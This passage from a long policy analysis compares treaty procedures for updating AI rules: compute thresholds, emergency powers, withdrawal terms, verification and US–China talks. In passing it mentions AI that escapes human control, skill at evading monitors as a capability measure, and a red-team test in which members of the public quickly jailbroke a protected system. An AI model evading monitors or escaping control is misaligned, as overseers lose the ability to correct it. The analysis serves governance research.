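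| List of training techniques that developers may use in monitored runs | Technical body | No waiting period in the text | Veto by any council member |
| A pause for one training run or a class of runs | Technical body | At once | Veto by any council member |
| The articles of the treaty | Council, by consensus | On the council's agreement | Review conference every three years |

An ordinary change stands unless Washington or Beijing vetoes it, but an urgent change lapses after 30 days unless both approve it. This seems a sensible check on the Director-General, who is unelected, but it also lets either government end an emergency measure by doing nothing. The text does not expressly stop the Director-General from making the same change again once it lapses.

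A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and ban "prohibited" research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. The division could move the boundary between the classes when conditions change or when a researcher asks. Every party would have a representative in the division, which is the only regular role the draft gives to ordinary members. The draft needs some correction, because its general list of articles that the technical body may update omits the one on research, although that article depends on the power to update it.

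The technical body could decide when a limit needs changing by testing models trained legally to see what a given amount of computation now achieves. The draft does not require such evidence before a change, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol must base an adjustment on an expert assessment.

Formal amendment would be quick too. The council would send a proposal to all parties with its reasons, and the amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. They would have no right to vote on amendments, ratify them or object to them. Scher and colleagues describe the bar for amendment as high, but it is high only for the two governments on the council. Amendments differ from technical changes mainly in that the council must actively agree to them, while a technical change goes through unless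 it is vetoed.

The draft's rapid-change clauses do not shorten the wait for it to enter into force. Several deadlines run from that date, such as the 120 days states have to move their large chip clusters into monitored sites, but no article sets the conditions for entry into force. The draft's precedent for a numerical cap, the 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, did not enter into force until December 1990.

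### Two governments deciding for everyone

General consent to a procedure is a weak defence of a power as broad as this one, which would let two governments rewrite the whole treaty for all the others. An unhappy party could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them under the control of others. A state that leaves the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, keeps its factories. The departing party would also remain exposed to "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes, if there was credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

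The drafters reply that any agreement depends on the United States and China, and that it can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve a change. Other powerful states could negotiate for a seat on the council, and the council could invite more parties to its debates. Members would also keep access to AI chips, which the draft denies to outsiders. These are good reasons for the United States and China to like the design, and for other states to sign under pressure. They do less to explain why a third government should accept a limit it had no part in setting, when even the UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen members to approve a decision.

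Scher and colleagues say that the council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, as they write correctly elsewhere. The NPT, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, has no board. The IAEA board has 35 members and takes most decisions by simple majority, so it is a poor precedent for a council of two members with vetoes.

The draft agreement also reverses the voting rule of a second model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which it bases its inspections of suspicious sites. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft requires consensus on its own council before an inspection can start, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

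Their commentary mentions a model that would answer part of the objection, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which separates amendments from technical changes. If its council recommends a technical change, the change stands unless a party objects within 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the notice of approval. This gives every government a chance to object but takes about nine months. The Director-General's 30-day power could cover only the start of that period.

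### Loosening by the same route

The Director-General could also use the emergency clause to raise limits. The clause covers "time-sensitive changes" where inaction poses a security risk, and it does not require those changes to make the limits stricter. Someone could argue, for instance, that a country outside the agreement was catching up and that members needed stronger models to defend themselves.

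Scher and colleagues think their draft resists pressure to relax its limits because that would require the council's consensus. Amendments and emergency changes lasting more than 30 days do need consensus, but the Director-General could make a shorter emergency change without it. A month may be long enough for a training run above the limit. They estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 16,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a week, ten times the upper limit. American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve the run unless the Director-General had also raised the lower threshold, above which their approval is required.

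Wrongly loosening a limit is a more serious mistake than needlessly tightening one. Needless tightening delays developers by a month, but a model built under a looser limit still exists after the change lapses. Allowing the Director-General to use the emergency power only to tighten limits would prevent the more serious mistake with little downside. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust limits in either direction, but only after a proposal has circulated for six months.

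### When to raise the limit, and how to leave

Scher and colleagues list circumstances in which the halt might end, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe, but they give no procedure for deciding when those circumstances have arrived. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how to decide this for a similar limit on training computation. None of the older treaties he surveyed, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone, has terms for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses are mainly for states that want to leave early.

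He judges possible conditions for raising a limit by four tests. The most important is accuracy, which is whether meeting the condition means that the danger has fallen. The others, in order, are respect for sovereignty, whether everyone can verify that the condition has been met, and precedent.

A fixed expiry date is the easiest condition to verify, but it doesn't measure risk, and developers could spend the last months preparing to surge ahead. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that raising the limit would be safe, because restricted AI may be safe when unrestricted AI is not. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. Finke rates progress in safety research as the most accurate condition but thinks nobody yet knows how to define how much is enough. In one of his examples, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers,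 and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised its limit too early.

One proposed agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then accept the conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. Postponing the decision leaves time to learn, but the parties would also have to agree to the extension. A government that wanted to remove the agreement's limit could therefore refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the limit would lapse after five years without any fast-track procedure.

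Finke recommends four months' notice for a state that wants to leave earlier because of extraordinary events. In his example, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a facility to date took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau had shorter notice periods.

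Finke's argument for a short notice period has a flaw. If an outsider can build a data centre in four months, so can a member, which could have one ready on the day its notice expired. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a 12-month period to give the other members time to make sure that the departing state can no longer train dangerous models. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up. With good monitoring of chips, the case for a short notice period mostly disappears.

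He misstates two precedents. The NPT's notice period is three months, not six, which supports his proposal. He also writes that Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan did so in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing. The second error matters because he cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to have no withdrawal clause if no outsider could build advanced AI. Members could not leave the treaty before the end of 1936, and Japan announced its departure at the first opportunity.

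### A broad convention with a list of protocols

A cap led by two rival powers would be hard to agree on at the start. Villalobos and Maas prefer their proposed framework convention, which has few firm duties and a list of protocols, partly because they fear the alternative is two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on light rules for model safety, while China might lead poorer countries towards a treaty on sharing the benefits of AI.

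The firm duties would include bans on AI systems that can plan far ahead, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or would be very easy to misuse. An existing or new institution would check compliance from the first day. If states could not agree on full verification, the convention would contain a basic version that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. States that complied could get access to other members' markets and to some of the benefits of AI. Villalobos and Maas take this idea from the nuclear non-proliferation system, where states that accept inspections get help with civilian nuclear power.

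Letting the conference build up verification is probably the most useful of these ideas for speed, because it avoids a new round of ratification. The list of protocols is weaker because a duty to negotiate by a date does not oblige anyone to agree, and WHO's members missed their deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. The list also provides no quick way to revise a protocol once it exists.

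The paper warns that many framework conventions, its historical model, have been ineffective. But it makes this model look better than it should by putting only four months between the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol. That figure runs from one treaty's entry into force to the other's, and leaves out the years of talks before either.

Their chapter complements a 2024 discussion paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The paper's proposed convention would have three aims: sharing the benefits of AI worldwide, reducing severe global risks, and making sure decisions about AI's future are legitimate and effective. One of its protocols would cover global risks to public safety and security.

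That proposal sets its thresholds by risk instead of computation, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's (2025) review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Only an international joint laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of control existed. Such thresholds don't need amending when training methods improve. But somebody has to judge each model's risk, and governments can dispute that judgement more easily than a count of chips.

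### Pausing a model without changing the rule

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that combines the two approaches. A compute threshold would determine which models need scrutiny. Auditors would then examine each model, the developer's management and its security against theft. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Such a pause would apply an existing rule to one developer, so no government would have to ratify it.

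The threshold would still need updating, and the proposals they review differ widely on its level:

| Proposal | Training computation at which rules begin |
|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ FLOP |

Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Heim and Koessler, who studied such thresholds in general, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues cite national and European precedents for letting officials make the revisions: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. These precedents are accurate but of limited help for an international agreement, because the officials answer to a government or parliament that can overrule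 them.

A fast pause also depends on good tests, and AI testing is not yet reliable. Small changes in how a tester words a question can alter the result, and the UK AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Whether a pause happens while the evidence is unclear therefore depends on who has to prove what. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe, which would make a pause the default. Righetti expects governments to need convincing proof of danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and such a trial takes time.

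The network also does not include China. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A pause the institutes ordered would not apply to a Chinese developer unless China joined.

### Treaty modules drafted before a crisis

All these proposals depend on governments wanting an agreement. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, doubt that they will without a shock. They blame rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, and private control of the technology. An AI crisis might briefly change governments' minds, so they want treaty texts ready in advance. They set three requirements:

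- **A fixed core.** States settle the scope, main duties, wording and means of implementation in the first draft, and agree in general terms on how to deal with violations.
- **Room to adapt.** The text comes in modules, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the sector and harm involved and amend them later.
- **Existing enforcement.** National and international bodies are ready to use powers they already have, with or without new ones.

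States would also agree in advance on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Crossing one would trigger a prepared response, such as a duty to report the threat. Some of this needs no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

Of the three crises used as evidence, the financial crisis of 2007–08 is the one with a successful response. It hit the major economies together, experts understood how it was spreading, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, turned an earlier body into the Financial Stability Board, and agreed on stricter bank capital rules, known as Basel III. Banks above a certain score for systemic importance now automatically face extra supervision and capital requirements,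 which would be a useful model for AI developers. But Basel III is not a treaty and has no legal force until national regulators adopt it, so the case supports preparing institutions more than preparing treaty texts.

In May 2017, the malicious software WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, including many in British hospitals. Technical experts in companies and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information informally, and a researcher stopped the spread by buying a web address. Britain then reorganised its response to cyber attacks. The attack changed little internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

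The study's example of failure is COVID-19, when governments disputed where the virus came from, distrusted expert advice and competed for vaccines. The study also describes WHO as too weak to take charge. This case raises doubts about the plan, since health already had binding regulations and a formal alarm, and many governments were slow to act even after WHO sounded it. Prepared rules evidently don't help much if governments choose not to act on them.

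Governments did not use a ready-made treaty in any of the three crises. The study's one example of a treaty drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment. The study claims that an American-led draft, ready years earlier, made possible a faster agreement on protecting the ozone layer. This does not fit the record, because HFCs do not harm ozone and the talks took seven years, with drafts under discussion from early on. Chernobyl, which the study mentions only briefly, is a much better precedent because the IAEA's existing guidelines gave the drafters of the 1986 treaties a head start.

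An agreement drafted in advance may not fit the crisis that comes. The modules proposed in the study to address this would help if the crisis hit an unexpected sector. They would help less if the core text was wrong, for instance if it limited the training of new models and the harm came from one already in wide use. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft would need much more intrusive controls once a dangerous model existed.

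Drafting in calmer times could also bring in poorer countries, many of which, according to the study, had little part in making the rules they had to live with after 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI as a place for informal talks. But early drafting could equally let a few well-staffed governments settle the core text years before anyone else reads it.

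## Which mechanism could speed up which AI rule

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could wait fourteen months for a tighter limit because a kilogram of CFCs did the same damage at the end of the wait as at the start. But a limit on the computation used to train AI becomes less effective while governments process it, because developers need less computation every year to train a model of a given ability.

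METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software work. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

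*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

A compute threshold depends more directly on algorithmic efficiency, or how much ability a developer gets from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,324 test scores from 179 models on a single scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An older estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is about threefold a year.

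### A threshold of 10²⁶ after fourteen months

Suppose a treaty requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the parties want to lower that threshold. The computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, so if the change takes L months to become binding, it falls by a factor of about 6^(L/12) in that time.

A Montreal adjustment takes six months of notice and about eight more to take effect, so L is about 14 months. By then, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.2 × 10²⁵, about an eighth as many. To keep covering the same models, parties would have had to propose the lower threshold at the start. Time horizons would have grown about fifteenfold over the same months.

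| Procedure | Months from proposal to binding rule | Fall in computation needed | Operations that then match today's 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution 1373 | 0.6, from the attacks | 1.1 times | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention | 9, from the council's recommendation | 4 times | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Montreal adjustment | 14 | 8 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
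| WHO health regulations, 2024 package | 20 | 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Tacit acceptance under MARPOL | 22 at least | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Montreal amendment | 25 to 33, for the first 20 or so states | 42 to 140 times | 2.4 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²³ |
| SOLAS with the four-year cycle | 48 on average | 1,300 times | 8 × 10²² |

These factors are rough, and the largest are little more than extrapolation. With the older threefold estimate, the factor for fourteen months would be 3.6 instead of 8. The pace may also have increased since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains had also doubled their pace, the factor for fourteen months would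 be about 65.

However, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A developer with little computation may therefore miss part of the gain. Leading companies also keep their best methods secret, which gives governments some time before anyone else can use those methods.

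The starting figure of 10²⁶ may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ to decide which models count as frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

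Anthropic has asked for a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on a 10²⁶ threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But if treaty parties proposed 10²⁵ today under the Montreal procedure, by the time it took effect it would cover models with roughly the same abilities as those a 10²⁶ threshold covers now.

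In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models and that the strongest may have used more compute. This is fair, but a treaty limit that misses most of a leading company's models would still have a large gap from the start.

### Ways to shorten the lag

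The Montreal drafters chose the waiting periods that make up nearly all of the fourteen months, and drafters of an AI treaty could choose shorter ones. One month of notice, same-day notification and a two-month wait would cut the lag to three months and the factor to about 1.6. Chemical companies needed time to close or convert factories, but a developer that has to run extra tests can probably start within weeks.

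With such a short deadline, some governments would probably refuse, as they did with the health regulations, unless national laws let a regulator adopt the new figure directly, much as the US Clean Air Act does for ozone.

The treaty could also schedule the threshold to fall sixfold each year unless the parties decide otherwise. The Montreal Protocol's dated cuts worked in a similar way. A schedule has no lag, but the drafters have to guess the rate. If they assumed sixfold and the real rate was threefold, the limit would be four times too strict after two years, and the opposite mistake would make it four times too loose.

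Yearly adjustments could correct such errors. Over the fourteen months that an adjustment takes, a wrong guess of this size would let the limit drift by a factor of slightly more than 2, compared with 8 if the treaty had no schedule. Combining a schedule with yearly adjustments seems the best available design for a compute threshold, and it doesn't depend on governments agreeing to very short deadlines.

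Test standards need a faster route than a conference that meets once a year. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too high to be told apart. Governments would therefore have to let a technical body replace the tests, while keeping a right to object. They could delegate the choice of questions fairly safely if the treaty defines what the tests are for. They would probably want to keep control of the pass mark, because it determines who may release a model.

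No procedure can keep a compute threshold useful indefinitely. By the chip estimate Scher and colleagues use, 160,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed to train an equally able model falls sixfold a year, about 740 chips could do it in the same time three years later. Davidson's point about scale makes 740 too low, but inspectors would still have to look for much smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also concludes that the amount of monitored computing has to grow or start out large.

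### Which procedure suits which rule

| AI rule | Procedure that suits it | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Scheduled cuts, corrected by Montreal-style adjustments | A treaty in force, shared expert reports, a quantity inspectors can count |
| Test standards | Updates by a technical body, with a right to object | Expert staff and access to the models |
| Incident alarms | A duty to notify, and an official who can alert every government | Companies that must report to their governments, and contact points that are always open |
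| Interim halt | Provisional application by the United States and China | An agreed text, an end date, and checks from the first day |
| New subjects, such as sharing the benefits of AI | A protocol or amendment that each state ratifies | Agreement on the substance |

An incident alarm is the easiest of these to create. A duty to report doesn't go out of date the way a numerical threshold does, so a delay of a few months does less harm. Governments could let states consent by signature, as the Chernobyl notification treaty does, and add a reporting deadline measured in hours. They would also need national laws that make companies report first because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, companies control most of the information on AI failures. Without some protection for states that report early, states would probably be as reluctant to report AI incidents as they have been to report outbreaks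 to the WHO.

An interim halt would have to start on the same day in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Provisional application lets both countries start together without waiting for ratification, and a fixed end date would keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent, as GATT in effect did. Inspections would also have to begin immediately, and an outside government cannot easily check a halt that covers only software research.

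Political support for a full halt is weak even among people who want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposes speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This is a small interim halt by one company, and no government or other developer can hold Anthropic to it.

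Fast-track mechanisms offer no real shortcut for new subjects, and a change in what governments measure could count as a new subject. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objected that this measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and reward.

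OpenAI's models support the objection. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Kaplan would instead track a combination of ability after all training, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI research AI systems do themselves.

If an AI treaty limited only computation, switching to any of these measures would require an amendment, as adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol did. Drafters could avoid this by listing several measures in the original treaty, leaving most without limits, and letting the parties set those limits later by adjustment. Some governments would resist, since they would be consenting to limits before knowing what they were.

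### What AI governance already has

The Montreal procedure worked because the parties had expert reports they trusted, quantities that governments could count, some means of checking, and a secretariat. For AI, parts of the first three exist, but there is almost nothing like a secretariat.

The closest thing to a shared expert body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, covers only non-military AI, and is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments can discuss the panel's work in the dialogue, but the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The panel could come to play the role that the ozone assessment panels played if it has access to the evidence.

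That is doubtful, because the most informative evidence sits inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove information it said could help other developers. That reason is understandable, and the assessment was still unusually open. But the Chinese government would have little reason to accept a limit based on an American group's reading of documents that Chinese officials could not see.

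Computation is easy to count in principle, and companies know roughly how much they use, but they usually keep the figures secret. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would weaken its competitive position somewhat. Anthropic has begun to publish other figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing between uses.

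Counting alone doesn't show what a number means. METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the improvement in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much. Researchers do not yet agree on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Ozone scientists had a firmer basis for interpreting their figures because they could calculate the damage done by a kilogram of each chemical.

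*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes verifying a slowdown by having each company log everything it runs on its chips and publish how much computing goes to each purpose. In its example, a slowdown cuts research on stronger models from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not be robust enough, but argue that further auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure to cheat.

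That would be impressive accuracy for a declaration of this kind, but it may not be enough for a cap on single training runs. If the 6 per cent error applies to a company's total computing, a company with a million H100 chips could hide 60,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. The method therefore suits a company-wide slowdown better than a ban on one large model.

Inspectors also need access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, according to 机器之心. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept rules giving third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Chip counts and power use reveal less, so a first agreement would probably have to rely on them.

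The IAEA acted as the secretariat for the Chernobyl treaties, but no organisation does this for limits on AI. To negotiate an AI treaty quickly, governments would first have to agree on which organisation would take that role.

### The United States and China in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel comes closest to the alarm described above. The two governments could set it up quickly because it needed no ratification. But the announcement creates no legal duty to use the channel, and other states depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on a warning.

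The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced less. President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

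The two governments therefore have no text to apply provisionally or give to a technical body to update. But both publicly accepted for the first time that they share a problem, and a written version of the military promise would be short.

The United States acted much faster under its own law in the same year. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, nineteen days later. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the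 result a licensing system in practice.

The department could act at once because it already had the legal power and the company was under its jurisdiction. The episode resembles a Montreal adjustment, where governments also consented in advance, except that only one government decides. Export controls cannot stop a Chinese developer. They govern transfers abroad and to foreigners, so they fit a released model better than a training run inside a company. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). That makes it hard for other governments to adopt the framework as a standard.

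Still, national law need not add many months to an international rule. If the United States accepted a new limit on released models, it could probably apply it to American companies within days, and China could probably do the same with Chinese ones. Most of the lead time would then be spent getting the two governments to agree.

### Whether bargaining is the real delay

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that better procedures cannot help much because the major powers don't want an agreement. The United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses and needs little from others. The United States and China would both have to expose secrets to verify a deal, and governments disagree about how much AI matters.

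He adds that when talks are slow, leaders reopen what their officials have already agreed each time they revise their view of AI. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important.

Bargaining between the United States and China over limits on dangerous training runs might take about four years, according to an estimate by the researcher Oliver Guest. The four years start from a "risk awareness moment", when officials become worried enough to consider extreme measures. A 2023 forecast written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre used Guest's estimate because his research was more detailed, though the forecaster personally expected one or two years.

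At a rate of sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability falls 1,300-fold during four years of talks and about threefold during the eight months between the adoption of a Montreal adjustment and its entry into force. Removing those eight months would hardly matter if four years of bargaining came first.

The forecast has so far been more accurate about how slow talks are than about what follows them. It put the chance that officials had already reached the moment in 2023 at 44 per cent for the Americans and a little over half for the Chinese. If both had, Guest's four years would end in 2027, but the two governments have not yet published a draft. If the moment came only with the summits of 2026, the four years would end in 2030.

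The forecast also cites a 70 per cent chance that an agreement would enter into force within six months, which looks optimistic. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the forecast's precedents, started work soon after the treaty entered into force in April 1997, but that was more than four years after governments signed it in January 1993. Provisional application could shorten that kind of wait.

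Procedure still matters because governments negotiate a first treaty once but have to update it repeatedly. If every revision took two years, the limits would fall behind by a factor of about 36 each time, however well the original talks had gone. Governments that cannot revise a limit quickly also have to get the first number right, which gives them more to argue about. The Montreal parties could accept modest limits in 1987 partly because they could tighten them later.

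Fast procedures can also lengthen the bargaining, as the fight over the shipping carbon price showed. Narrow powers should cause less delay because they are easier to accept. Governments should more readily agree to a clause that lets them lower a compute threshold on a published schedule than to one that lets them regulate whatever they later consider dangerous. They might still fight over the narrower clause if it determined which countries could build the strongest models.

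Bargaining time also varies widely. Governments adopted the Chernobyl treaties only five months after the accident. Leicht expects AI agreements to come out of crisis summits and, like Wilkinson and colleagues, wants modular proposals prepared for them. His argument about reopened bargains also supports this, because a short text that leaves the numbers to a later procedure gives leaders less to reopen.

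He wrote before the United States and China had an incident channel or had discussed joint guardrails, and those talks weaken his claim that no major power has an incentive to start. They don't yet show that either country would accept a limit. A binding duty to report serious incidents would be an easier way to test whether they are willing, since the channel already exists and neither government would have to give up a model.
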